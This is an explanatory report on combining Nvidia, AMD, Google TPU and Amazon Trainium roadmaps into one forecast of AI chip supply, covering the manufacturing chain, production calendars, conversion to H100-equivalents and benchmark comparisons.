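# Combining Nvidia, AMD, Google TPU and Amazon Trainium roadmaps into one forecast of AI chip supply

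## What a total supply projection counts

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip designed to train and run AI models. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs, called graphics processing units (GPUs), to outside customers. Google designs its tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon its Trainium chip mostly for their own data centers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, these four American companies and China's Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. A total supply projection for the four adds up the computing power that their chips will provide in a future period, usually a calendar year.

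AI forecasters want a total because chip supply limits how many large models developers can train and how many people they can serve. Energy planners convert the total into electricity demand. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the chips sold so far draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, not counting the servers and buildings around them. US export control officials set their limits by chip performance, and they need a world total to judge how much a licensed shipment would matter. The total also matters to legislators who set legal requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because chip supply affects how many companies could exceed that threshold.

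### From wafer to data center

None of the four designers manufactures its own accelerators. Nvidia, for example, designs a GPU and then orders logic wafers from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry for the leading accelerators of all four companies is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Each logic wafer is a 300 mm silicon disc that carries the computing circuits and yields dozens of usable dies, the separate pieces of patterned silicon.

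The dies need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so each accelerator also carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which three companies make: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the dies and the stacks in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the parts sit side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, with much denser connections than conventional packaging allows. Most forecasters count each finished package as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data notes that he was counting dies, two to a package, so the comparable figure is three million packages.

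Contract manufacturers then turn packages into boards, servers and racks. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among those that assemble and test its products. The most common Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs, which cannot run until a data center operator provides power, cooling and a network.

The other three designers' chips take much the same route, with different companies at the two ends:

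| Step | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | AMD | Google, with Broadcom | Annapurna Labs (part of Amazon), with Marvell and Alchip |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | From the same three makers | From the same three makers | From the same three makers |
| Packaging | CoWoS at TSMC | CoWoS at TSMC | CoWoS at TSMC | CoWoS at TSMC |
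| First buyer | Server makers, distributors, cloud companies | Server makers, distributors, cloud companies | Google, from Broadcom | Amazon |

Google decides the TPU's architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. The sale therefore appears in Broadcom's accounts, while Google's accounts include the cost only as part of capital spending. Amazon does more of the work itself, through a chip designer it acquired, and its outside partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. AMD's annual filing lists several packaging and testing partners for its products as a whole, including two joint ventures with China's Tongfu Microelectronics, but Epoch AI attributes a share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to AMD's accelerators.

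Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the vendor books the sale, and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. On that timing, an accelerator sold in the first week of January 2027 contains silicon from a logic wafer finished in October 2026. Vendors place orders even earlier. Nvidia reports that it has waited more than 12 months for some supplies during shortages.

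### Why a roadmap gives no volumes

A roadmap is a vendor's public schedule of upcoming chips. It lists model names, launch dates and speeds, but almost never quantities. In the *Business* chapter of its early 2026 filing, Nvidia wrote that its Rubin platform would begin production shipments in the second half of fiscal 2027, roughly August 2026 to January 2027, and would cut the cost of each token (a unit of model output) by up to ten times compared with Blackwell. Both statements could be true whether Nvidia shipped ten thousand Rubin chips in that period or a million.

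The first real evidence of Vera Rubin's volume came from Nvidia's financial results. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported the platform's sales for the quarter that Nvidia announced in November 2026. The $20 billion was a little under a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia gave for the same quarter. To convert that revenue into a number of chips, a forecaster has to know what Nvidia charged per GPU and how much of the $20 billion paid for other parts of the system.

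AMD's plans raise a similar difficulty with a different unit. In its 2026 shareholder letter, AMD promised first production shipments of its MI400 series, and of the Helios rack that holds the chips, for the second half of 2026. The only quantity it gave for these shipments was a one-gigawatt first deployment for Meta. A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the number of chips depends on how much power each chip draws and how much goes to everything else.

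Launch dates can also be a poor guide to what a factory is making. Nvidia warns investors that it often ships old and new architectures at the same time, that customers may put off a new one if their data centers are not ready for it, and that public announcements of intended purchases are often non-binding. AMD says customers can revise or cancel some orders without penalty. Governments can also restrict sales. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 to China, where it was already on sale, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

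A forecast needs a source other than the roadmap for the number of chips. Depending on the company, that may be revenue, a design partner's accounts, a passing remark on an earnings call or factory capacity. The forecast still uses the roadmap's chip speeds to convert those numbers to a common unit, and its dates as an indication of which model will replace which.

### Produced, delivered, installed, used

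Published chip counts refer to different stages between production and use, and the stage is often unstated. A chip counts as produced once it has passed packaging and final testing. It counts as sold when the vendor books the revenue. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do this on delivery to their immediate customer, so sale and delivery nearly coincide in their accounts. But that customer may be a server assembler, and the chip may not be installed and running until weeks or months after the assembler passes it on. An installed chip can also sit idle, so a count of chips in use can be lower still.

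The gaps between these counts can be large. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200 GPUs at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers awaiting export approval. Those chips would count toward that year's production but not its sales. Company statements can also be unclear about which stage they count. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running. Delivered packages are the practical choice for a yearly supply figure because vendors' accounts record deliveries.

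Yearly production is also easy to confuse with the installed base, which is every accelerator in service at a given date. Suppose production doubles each year and no chip ever leaves service. The latest year's output is then half of the installed base, and the latest two years' output is three quarters. A reader who confuses yearly production with the installed base is therefore wrong by a factor of two. Retirements have little effect when production grows this fast. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia data center GPU typically lasts three to six years, and if operators scrapped every chip after three, the installed base in this example would fall by only an eighth. Epoch AI's cumulative totals don't explicitly account for retirements, and the resulting error would grow if production levelled off.

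A chip's designer, owner and user can be three different companies, and each might mention it in public. For example, OpenAI's models may run on an Nvidia GPU in a Microsoft data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Its median estimates of what five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100), about two fifths of the more than 15 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. Those 6.1 million are already included in the fleets of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the other owners, so adding users to owners would count them twice.

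Even the first buyer of a chip may not be its eventual owner. Nvidia's *Segment Information* note estimates that 76% of the company's fiscal 2026 data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Counting supply by designer avoids most of these problems, because each chip then counts toward exactly one of the four companies. Export control analysts still have to work out who owns the chips. Energy planners have to estimate when the chips will be installed, then roughly double their rated power to cover the rest of the site.

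### The sum and its limit

With delivered packages as the count, the whole calculation fits in two lines. For a given year,

C = Σₘ Uₘ × hₘ

subject to Σₘ Uₘ × aₘₖ ≤ Sₖ for each shared input k.

C is the year's total supply in H100e, summed over every chip model m from every designer. Uₘ is the number of packages of model m delivered in the year, and hₘ is the H100e per package. In the second line, k is an input, which can be logic wafers, CoWoS wafers or HBM. aₘₖ is how much of input k one package of model m uses, including losses to defects, and Sₖ is how much of that input accelerator makers can get.

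Counting units alone would be misleading because chips differ in computing power. A million Google TPU v7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e, while a million Amazon Trainium2 chips equal about 0.67 million. Together, these two million chips equal roughly 3 million H100e, but a different mix of the two would change that total even if the number of chips stayed the same.

The second line turns four separate forecasts into one. If projections for Google and Nvidia would each take 60% of next year's packaging capacity, they cannot both be right. Sₖ is close to a physical ceiling for CoWoS and HBM, but for logic it depends partly on price. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took the great bulk of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, most of which went into phones, PCs and other products. Accelerator makers could get more logic wafers by outbidding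 phone makers, whereas more packaging or memory had to wait for new production lines. Sₖ also has to cover the months when the inputs are used, which come before the chips are sold. Because of the eight-week lag, Epoch AI assigns two thirds of the packaging for chips sold in a quarter to the quarter before.

Forecasters can fill in the formula in two ways. For a bottom-up estimate, they find Uₘ for each model, usually by dividing the vendor's revenue by an average price, and add up the results. For a top-down estimate, they start from Sₖ and work out how many packages the factories could produce. The bottom-up method shows who makes what, but its prices and product splits are all guesses, and most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for its sales estimates span a factor of about two. The top-down method has fewer inputs and cannot exceed what the factories can make, but it requires an assumed mix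 of models to produce a chip count and doesn't account for whether anyone will buy the chips. Forecasters therefore use the second method to check the first. When Epoch AI compared its bottom-up figures for 2025 with the year's estimated supply, it found about a 5% chance that they required more HBM than existed and almost no chance that they required more CoWoS capacity than existed. This check is useful only if the two estimates rest on different evidence, and sometimes they don't. Morgan Stanley's forecast of Trainium output for 2025, for instance, came from estimates of how TSMC would divide up its CoWoS wafers. A forecaster who uses that figure as Amazon's bottom-up volume and then tests the total against CoWoS capacity is, for Amazon's part of the total, comparing one packaging estimate with another.

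## Turning vendor roadmaps into a production calendar

The bottom-up sum needs a package count for each model, which a forecaster can't estimate without knowing which models each vendor ships in the period. A production calendar lists these models in a table with one row per chip. Each row gives the date the chip first ships and the date it reaches full volume, when it becomes its maker's main product. The row also gives the chip's process node (the generation of manufacturing technology), dies per package, memory, speed and rack size, which later steps use.

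Speed has three columns because a chip calculates faster when it stores each number in fewer bits. BF16 uses sixteen bits, FP8 eight and FP4 four. Speeds are in petaflops (10¹⁵ calculations per second).

| Chip | First shipment | Full volume | Node | Compute dies | HBM | FP4 | FP8 | BF16 | Chips per rack or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (B300) | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | TSMC 4NP | 2 | 288 GB | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 72 |
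| Nvidia Rubin | Aug–Oct 2026 | Early 2027 (est.) | 3 nm class | 2 | 288 GB | 35 (50 sparse) | 17.5 | 4 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | 2028 (est.) | – | 4 | 1 TB | 100 | – | – | 144 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AMD MI350 series (MI355X) | Mid-2025 | Early 2026 (est.) | 3 nm | 8 | 288 GB | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 per server |
| AMD MI400 series (MI455X) | Second half of 2026 | 2027 (est.) | 2 nm | – | 432 GB | 40 | 20 | – | 72 |
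| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2026 (est.) | – | 2 | 192 GB | – | 4.6 | 2.3 | 64 |
| Google TPU 8 chips | 2026 | 2027 (est.) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Late 2024 | 2025 | – | 2 | 96 GB | None | 1.3 | 0.67 | 64 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 (est.) | 3 nm | 2 | 144 GB | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 64 or 144 |
| Amazon Trainium3SR | Dec 2026 (limited preview) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
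| Amazon Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 | 2028 (est.) | – | – | 288 GB | 25 | At least 7.6 | – | Up to 1,152 |

A dash marks a gap the forecaster still has to fill. The estimated dates assume that a new chip takes two or three quarters to become its maker's main product, as Nvidia's Blackwell did.

Some rows are more reliable than others. Rubin's memory and speeds come from Nvidia's product page as it stood in November 2026. The same specifications for Trainium2 and Trainium3 come from *Trainium3 Architecture*, a technical guide by Amazon Web Services. The Blackwell Ultra figures come from the hardware site 3dtested, and the timing of that chip's ramp comes from Epoch AI. The rows for Rubin Ultra, Feynman, AMD and Google hold preview or launch figures, which a forecaster should check against each company's current page.

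How much one chip improves on another can depend on which column is compared. From Trainium2 to Trainium3, FP8 speed nearly doubled, from 1,299 to 2,517 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), while BF16 speed rose only from 667 to 671. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra in FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16. H100e figures therefore depend heavily on the column used to calculate them, so the calendar should keep all three columns until the forecaster chooses one.

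Nvidia also gives two FP4 speeds for Rubin, 50 petaflops for inference (running a finished model) and 35 for training. The higher speed is sparse, which assumes the chip can skip some of the arithmetic because some numbers are zero, and the lower is dense, with no skipping. Writers easily confuse sparse and dense speeds. 3dtested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives Rubin about 16 petaflops of FP8 and describes this as 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra. That ratio implies 10 petaflops for Blackwell Ultra, twice the figure in the site's own table, and the 10 is probably a sparse speed.

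### What an announcement date means

Nvidia names its chips years ahead. At its GTC conference in March 2025, it unveiled Blackwell Ultra and previewed Rubin for 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027, as reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. It also named Feynman for 2028. Early naming helps large customers, who have to plan buildings and power supplies around a rack long before it exists, but forecasters can learn little from it about when production starts.

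Rubin has at least four more dates after that preview:

- In January 2026 Nvidia "officially launched" the Vera Rubin platform, in the words of Tom's Hardware, with systems due in the second half of the year.
- In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia booked the first $20 billion of sales.
- In November its product page carried the headline "now in full production", above a news item in which the platform "is ramping into full production".
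- On December 1 AWS began renting out Vera Rubin machines, as Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reported.

The calendar uses the second of these as its first-shipment date, because vendors record revenue when they deliver chips. Counting supply from the January launch would have put Rubin chips in data centers at least two quarters too early, while waiting for cloud rental would have missed a quarter with $20 billion of sales.

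Amazon announces its chips at re:Invent, its cloud conference each December. It introduced Trainium3 there in 2024 and made it generally available a year later, according to The Letter Two's *AWS Makes Trainium3 and Trainium3 UltraServers Generally Available* (2025). General availability means any cloud customer can rent the chip, but Amazon starts using it earlier. The day Trainium3 became generally available, Amazon said Bedrock, its service for running AI models, was already using the chip in production.

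The one-year gap isn't a rule, though. Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025 without a launch date. A year later, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the first systems would "start landing in production" in the second half of 2027, at least nineteen months after the announcement. Amazon's dates may also soon refer to a different kind of event. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company will sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Some shipments will then go to other companies' data centers, and cloud rental dates won't reflect them.

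Google has tended to announce a TPU when production is already ramping, so its announcements are a better sign of near-term supply than Nvidia's but give forecasters much less warning. Google also moves its orders quickly from one model to the next, which is easier when the designer is the main customer. In a production calendar, the older TPU's row can therefore end soon after the new one starts, while rows for Nvidia and AMD chips need to extend well past the next generation's launch. Blackwell first shipped in late 2024, and Nvidia was still selling its predecessor, Hopper, in late 2025. With AMD's MI400 series arriving in the second half of 2026, forecasters should expect MI350 sales to continue into 2027.

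### Trainium3SR

In December 2026, Amazon also announced Trainium3SR, which fits the table badly. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, says it pairs Trainium3 with a new chip built around SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself. Trainium3 reads the whole prompt at once, a step called prefill that requires a lot of calculation. The SRAM chip then handles decoding, in which the model produces its answer one token at a time and most of the delay comes from moving data out of memory.

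Amazon demonstrated the pairing with Ergo, a model it released the same day. Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip. Users get answers faster as a result, but these figures don't measure peak computing speed, so they are not in the table's speed columns.

The name Trainium3SR is ambiguous. Dotson uses it for the pair, while Xie and colleagues place it among SRAM chips. A forecaster who reads that Amazon has installed some number of Trainium3SR "units" has to find out whether each one includes a Trainium3 that another count already covers. If the new chip, unlike an ordinary accelerator, needs no HBM, a shortage of HBM won't limit its production, and an HBM-based estimate of Amazon's output will omit it. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack, a comparable companion to Rubin, will raise the same questions. The effect on the 2026 total is small because Amazon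 offers Trainium3SR only in limited preview, with more capacity to follow over the next few months.

### How specifications move before launch

When Amazon first described Trainium4 in December 2025, it targeted at least six times Trainium3's FP4 speed, three times its FP8 speed and four times its memory bandwidth. At re:Invent 2026, Garman raised the FP4 target to ten times and the bandwidth target to five times, and said memory capacity would be double Trainium3's. Trainium3 delivers 2.5 petaflops of FP4, so the old target implies about 15 petaflops and the new one 25. The revision would therefore raise a late-2027 forecast of FP4 computing power per Trainium4 chip by two thirds, even if Amazon's wafer orders stayed the same.

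That gain doesn't apply to every number format. Trainium3 runs FP4 no faster than FP8, whereas Amazon's original Trainium4 targets had FP4 running twice as fast as FP8. If that ratio still holds, the new FP8 speed is five times Trainium3's, or 12.6 petaflops. If Amazon has improved only FP4, the FP8 speed could be as low as the original target of three times Trainium3's, or 7.6 petaflops. In either case, "ten times the compute" overstates the FP8 gain by at least a factor of two.

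Part of the improvement came from the design process. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) that AWS had AI agents run hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use. In less than a week, the agents made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient, work that used to take months. A more efficient circuit lets a chip do more calculations within the same power limit. This was one of the key reasons for the higher target, though it can't account for all of the two-thirds increase.

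Rubin's specifications have gone both up and down. Early descriptions gave it about 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia listed 22 at the January 2026 launch and again in a June 2026 datasheet, which marked the specifications as preliminary and subject to change. By November the product page listed 19.2. The speed of each GPU's links to its neighbours also fell, from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. The datasheet and the November page list the same calculation speeds, 35 petaflops of dense FP4 and 17.5 of FP8, so a total in H100e would not have changed between June and November. But an estimate of how many users the chips could serve might have changed, because memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model produces tokens.

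A calendar should therefore store the date of each specification next to its value and keep the old values. Rubin's FP8 speed rose by less than a tenth from its early figure of about 16 petaflops, while Trainium4's FP4 target rose by two thirds in a year. Two chips are too few to set a reliable error margin, but they suggest that the margin should be wide for any accelerator still a year from launch.

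### Rack names that count different things

The number at the end of Nvidia's rack names looks like a GPU count, and Nvidia has used it to count both packages and dies. In the NVL72, the rack for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, it counts packages. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count dies instead from Rubin on. A Rubin package holds two computing dies, so a rack with 72 packages became the NVL144. TweakTown described the NVL144 as "far larger" than the racks before it, although it had no more packages than the NVL72. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to calling the Rubin rack the NVL72.

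Both names are still in use, and they refer to the same number of packages. If a cloud company ordered 1,000 racks under the 2025 name, it ordered 72,000 packages, but a forecaster who read the number in the name as a package count would have recorded 144,000. The planned Rubin Ultra rack, announced as the NVL576, had 144 packages of four dies each, or 576 dies in total. Nvidia's standard block of eight Rubin racks also has 576 GPUs, but in that figure each GPU is a package, so the block has four times as many packages as the NVL576.

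Amazon's naming is less confusing. It calls a group of tightly linked chips an UltraServer, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists one version with 64 Trainium3 chips and another with 144. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls the same systems NL32x2 and NL72x2, which suggests that each consists of two halves. Tom's Hardware wrote of 144 chips "per rack" and noted that the larger system matches the FP8 speed of a Blackwell Ultra NVL72, though it uses twice as many packages. The safest entry in the calendar is the number of packages that share one fast network, listed beside the vendor's name for the system.

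Generation numbers need the same care. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) calls Trainium3 the company's "fourth-generation" AI chip. The Letter Two calls the same chip third-generation, and 凤凰网 uses "fourth-generation" for Trainium4. Matching articles by that phrase would merge the rows for Trainium3 and Trainium4, whose FP4 speeds differ by a factor of ten.

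### From the calendar to quantities

The calendar shows that two chips were on sale in the same quarter, but not how much of each the vendor shipped. For that, a forecaster needs the product mix. When it is expressed in revenue, the number of packages of model m sold in quarter q is

Uₘ,q = sₘ,q × R_q ÷ Pₘ

where R_q is the vendor's accelerator revenue for the quarter, sₘ,q is the share of it that came from model m, and Pₘ is the average selling price.

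Nvidia's quarter from November 2024 to January 2025 is a good example because Blackwell had just started shipping and Hopper was still the main product. Nvidia disclosed $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, which Epoch AI puts at about a third of the roughly $33 billion total. Epoch AI also estimates that the H20, a slower Hopper chip made for China, brought in about 13% of revenue over the period when Nvidia could sell it. Applying that share to this quarter leaves 54% for the ordinary Hopper chips, the H100 and H200. The prices below are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

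| Chip | Revenue share | Revenue | Price per package | Packages | Share of packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 33% | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 300,000 | 23% |
| H100 and H200 | 54% | $17.7 billion | $28,200 | 630,000 | 49% |
| H20 | 13% | $4.3 billion | $12,200 | 350,000 | 28% |

Blackwell brought in more than twice as much revenue as the H20, yet Nvidia probably sold fewer Blackwell packages. When prices differ this much, a product's share of revenue is a poor estimate of its share of chips. Uncertainty about Blackwell's price matters less. Epoch AI's full range of $33,000 to $42,000 gives a count of about 260,000 to 330,000 packages. Misreading the production calendar would cause a much larger error. A forecaster who assigned the whole quarter's revenue to Blackwell because it had launched would have counted nearly 900,000 packages, about three times the likely number.

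The changeover was fast but uneven. In the next quarter Blackwell reached nearly 70% of computing revenue, and Nvidia described the transition as nearly complete. One quarter later, H100 and H200 sales rose again. By then Blackwell Ultra was replacing the first Blackwell chips. It made up perhaps half of Blackwell revenue by July 2025 and two thirds by October. Nvidia was therefore selling three flagship models at once for part of 2025, and a calendar that listed only one current chip per vendor would have been wrong in every quarter.

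Rubin is now at the same stage, with about 19% of data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Blackwell started higher, at a third, although the Rubin figure covers a whole platform and not just GPUs. Blackwell's share then roughly doubled in one quarter, rising 37 percentage points. If Rubin's share also doubles, it will be around 40% in the quarter to January 2027, and Rubin will overtake the older chips in the spring. If it rises by 37 points instead, it will be about 55%, and Rubin will already be Nvidia's main product by January.

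## Converting different chips into one unit

One Nvidia Rubin can perform as many 8-bit calculations per second as thirteen Amazon Trainium2 chips. The H100e formula in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation accounts for such differences by dividing each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100, which is 1,979 teraflops:

hₘ = peak dense 8-bit speed of model m ÷ 1,979 teraflops

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit speed because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models, and the major labs also train with them.

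AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* lists 1,299 dense teraflops per chip, so one Trainium2 is 1,299 ÷ 1,979 = 0.66 H100e, or about two thirds of an H100. It also lists a sparse speed of 2,563 teraflops. A forecaster who used the sparse figure by mistake would get 1.30 H100e and nearly double Amazon's contribution.

The table repeats the division for seven chips and then compares their memory and power with the H100's in the same way.

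| Chip | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Memory capacity (H100 = 1) | Chip power (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (in a GB200 rack) | 5.0 | 2.53 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 8.84 | 5.7 | 3.6 | – |
| AMD MI300X | 2.61 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4.61 | 2.33 | – | 2.4 | 1.4 (est.) |
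| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.52 | 1.27 | 1.5 | 1.8 | – |

The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the memory and power figures for the H100, B200 and MI300X. The MI300X's 8-bit speed is twice the 16-bit speed given there. SemiAnalysis puts Trainium2 at about 500 watts. The TPU's speed is Google's figure of 42.5 exaflops for a full system, divided by the system's 9,216 chips. The TPU's power figure of 1 kilowatt is a rough estimate based on a contract discussed below.

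The same chip name can cover different performance ratings. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia rates a B200 in a GB200 rack about 10% faster than a standalone B200, so the rack version counts as 2.53 H100e and the standalone version as about 2.3.

The memory columns matter because bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text. Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a B200 but only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so an H100e total overstates how much Rubin adds to memory-limited work. It understates the contribution of Trainium2, which is much slower than the H100 but has nearly as much bandwidth and more memory capacity.

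The choice of number format can also change the ratio. Tom's Hardware lists the B200 at 10 petaflops in 4-bit and its successor, the B300, at 15, while both reach 5 petaflops in 8-bit. Both are therefore 2.53 H100e on Epoch AI's definition, even though the B300 is 50% faster at 4-bit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also reports H100e but defines it by total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. On that definition, the B300's 4-bit speed makes it 3.8 H100e, so a forecaster has to check the definitions before comparing two totals.

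### How the unit changes each vendor's share

Suppose the four vendors deliver eight million packages in a year: four million B200s at $37,200 each, two million TPU v7s at $12,000, 1.5 million Trainium2s at $4,000 and half a million MI300Xs at $12,500. The quantities are invented, but the prices are midpoints or central estimates from Epoch AI.

| Unit | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
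| Packages | 50% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| H100e | 62% | 28% | 6% | 4% |
| Memory capacity | 55% | 28% | 10% | 7% |
| Chip power | 61% | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| Purchase cost | 80% | 13% | 3% | 3% |

Amazon has almost a fifth of the packages but only 3% of the spending. Google's share is steady until the last row, where it halves. The cost row differs because prices include profit margins as well as the cost of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so most of its price is Nvidia's margin. The $4,000 for Trainium2 is what Amazon pays for the chip.

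### Why equal peak speed can mean unequal work

Peak speed is what a chip would reach if its arithmetic circuits were never idle. To measure how close a program comes to the hardware's limits, *AccelOpt* (2025), a study of software for Trainium, first calculates the shortest possible running time, T:

T = max(data moved ÷ memory bandwidth, matrix operations ÷ peak matrix speed, other operations ÷ peak speed for those operations)

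The fraction of peak is then T ÷ t, where t is the measured time. If the first term is the largest, faster arithmetic does not shorten T. A perfect program would score 100% and still leave the matrix circuits idle much of the time.

Some losses come from a mismatch between chip and model. The TPU v7 multiplies matrices on a grid 256 cells wide and fills unused cells with zeros. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model whose attention layers use matrices 128 wide and so can reach at most half of the TPU's peak. GPUs work on smaller blocks and lose much less. Software can recover some of the lost speed. In one test, Google's engineers raised throughput by 16.5% just by rearranging how the TPU stores data from earlier tokens.

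Large models also have to run on several chips that exchange results, so the size and speed of the network can affect performance, depending on the job. In 2025 results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, a GB200 running DeepSeek R1 delivered almost the same throughput per GPU in a group of 8 as in a rack of 72, according to figures in Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*. Differences are larger when each user needs a fast answer. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user. A million tokens cost $5.92 on a GB200 rack and $2.10 on a GB300 rack, though the two chips have the same H100e. AMD's MI355X could not reach that speed.

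### What tests have measured

The least favorable result for AMD comes from *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), a study by the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center, which is part of German academia. Its researchers ran Llama 3 8B on three GPUs. At full power, the H100 processed 30,271 tokens per second in training and the MI300X processed 16,843, despite the AMD chip's higher peak speed. The researchers had stability problems with AMD's software and used only four of the eight chips in the AMD server to make the comparison fair. They also tested Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but twice the memory bandwidth of the H100 version they tested. The H200 was 13% faster than the H100 in training and 10% faster in inference.

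AMD's newer MI355X has done better. It beat the GB200 by 27% in the MLPerf comparison of eight-chip systems running Llama 3.1 405B. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic* (2026) puts it ahead of the B200 on two of three models. On the third, Kimi-K2.6, the B200 was ahead when the number of simultaneous requests was low or moderate, and behind when it was high. This was a partnered study, and the MI355X's largest lead came from a test in which the two chips ran different software.

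For the TPU, Ibarra and colleagues used InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that runs tests continuously across hundreds of chips (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*). The model was Qwen3.5 397B in 8-bit format. At 20 tokens per second per user, a TPU v7 produced 9,364 tokens per second in total, compared with 8,903 for a B200 and 8,925 for a B300. At most other speeds the Nvidia chips produced more, but the TPU was often cheaper per token. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on the TPU, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300. Nvidia kept its lead in 4-bit format, which the TPU v7 does not support directly.

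Amazon compares Trainium3 with its predecessor rather than a rival's chip. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* reports Amazon's claim that Trainium3 has three times its predecessor's throughput per chip on OpenAI's GPT-OSS model.

| Workload | Chips compared | Ratio of peak 8-bit speeds | Measured ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, training | MI300X to H100 | 1.32 | 0.56 | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
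| Llama 3 8B, inference | MI300X to H100 | 1.32 | 0.84 | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
| Llama 3.1 405B, inference | MI355X to GB200 | 1.00 | 1.27 | Wccftech |
| GPT-OSS-120B, inference | MI355X to B200 | 1.11 | 1.30 | Signal65 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, inference | MI355X to B200 | 1.11 | 1.27 | Signal65 |
| Kimi-K2.6, inference | MI355X to B200 | 1.11 | 0.86 | Signal65 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, inference at 20 tokens/s per user | TPU v7 to B200 | 1.02 | 1.05 | Ibarra and colleagues |
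| GPT-OSS, inference | Trainium3 to Trainium2 | 1.94 | 3.0 | NAND Research |

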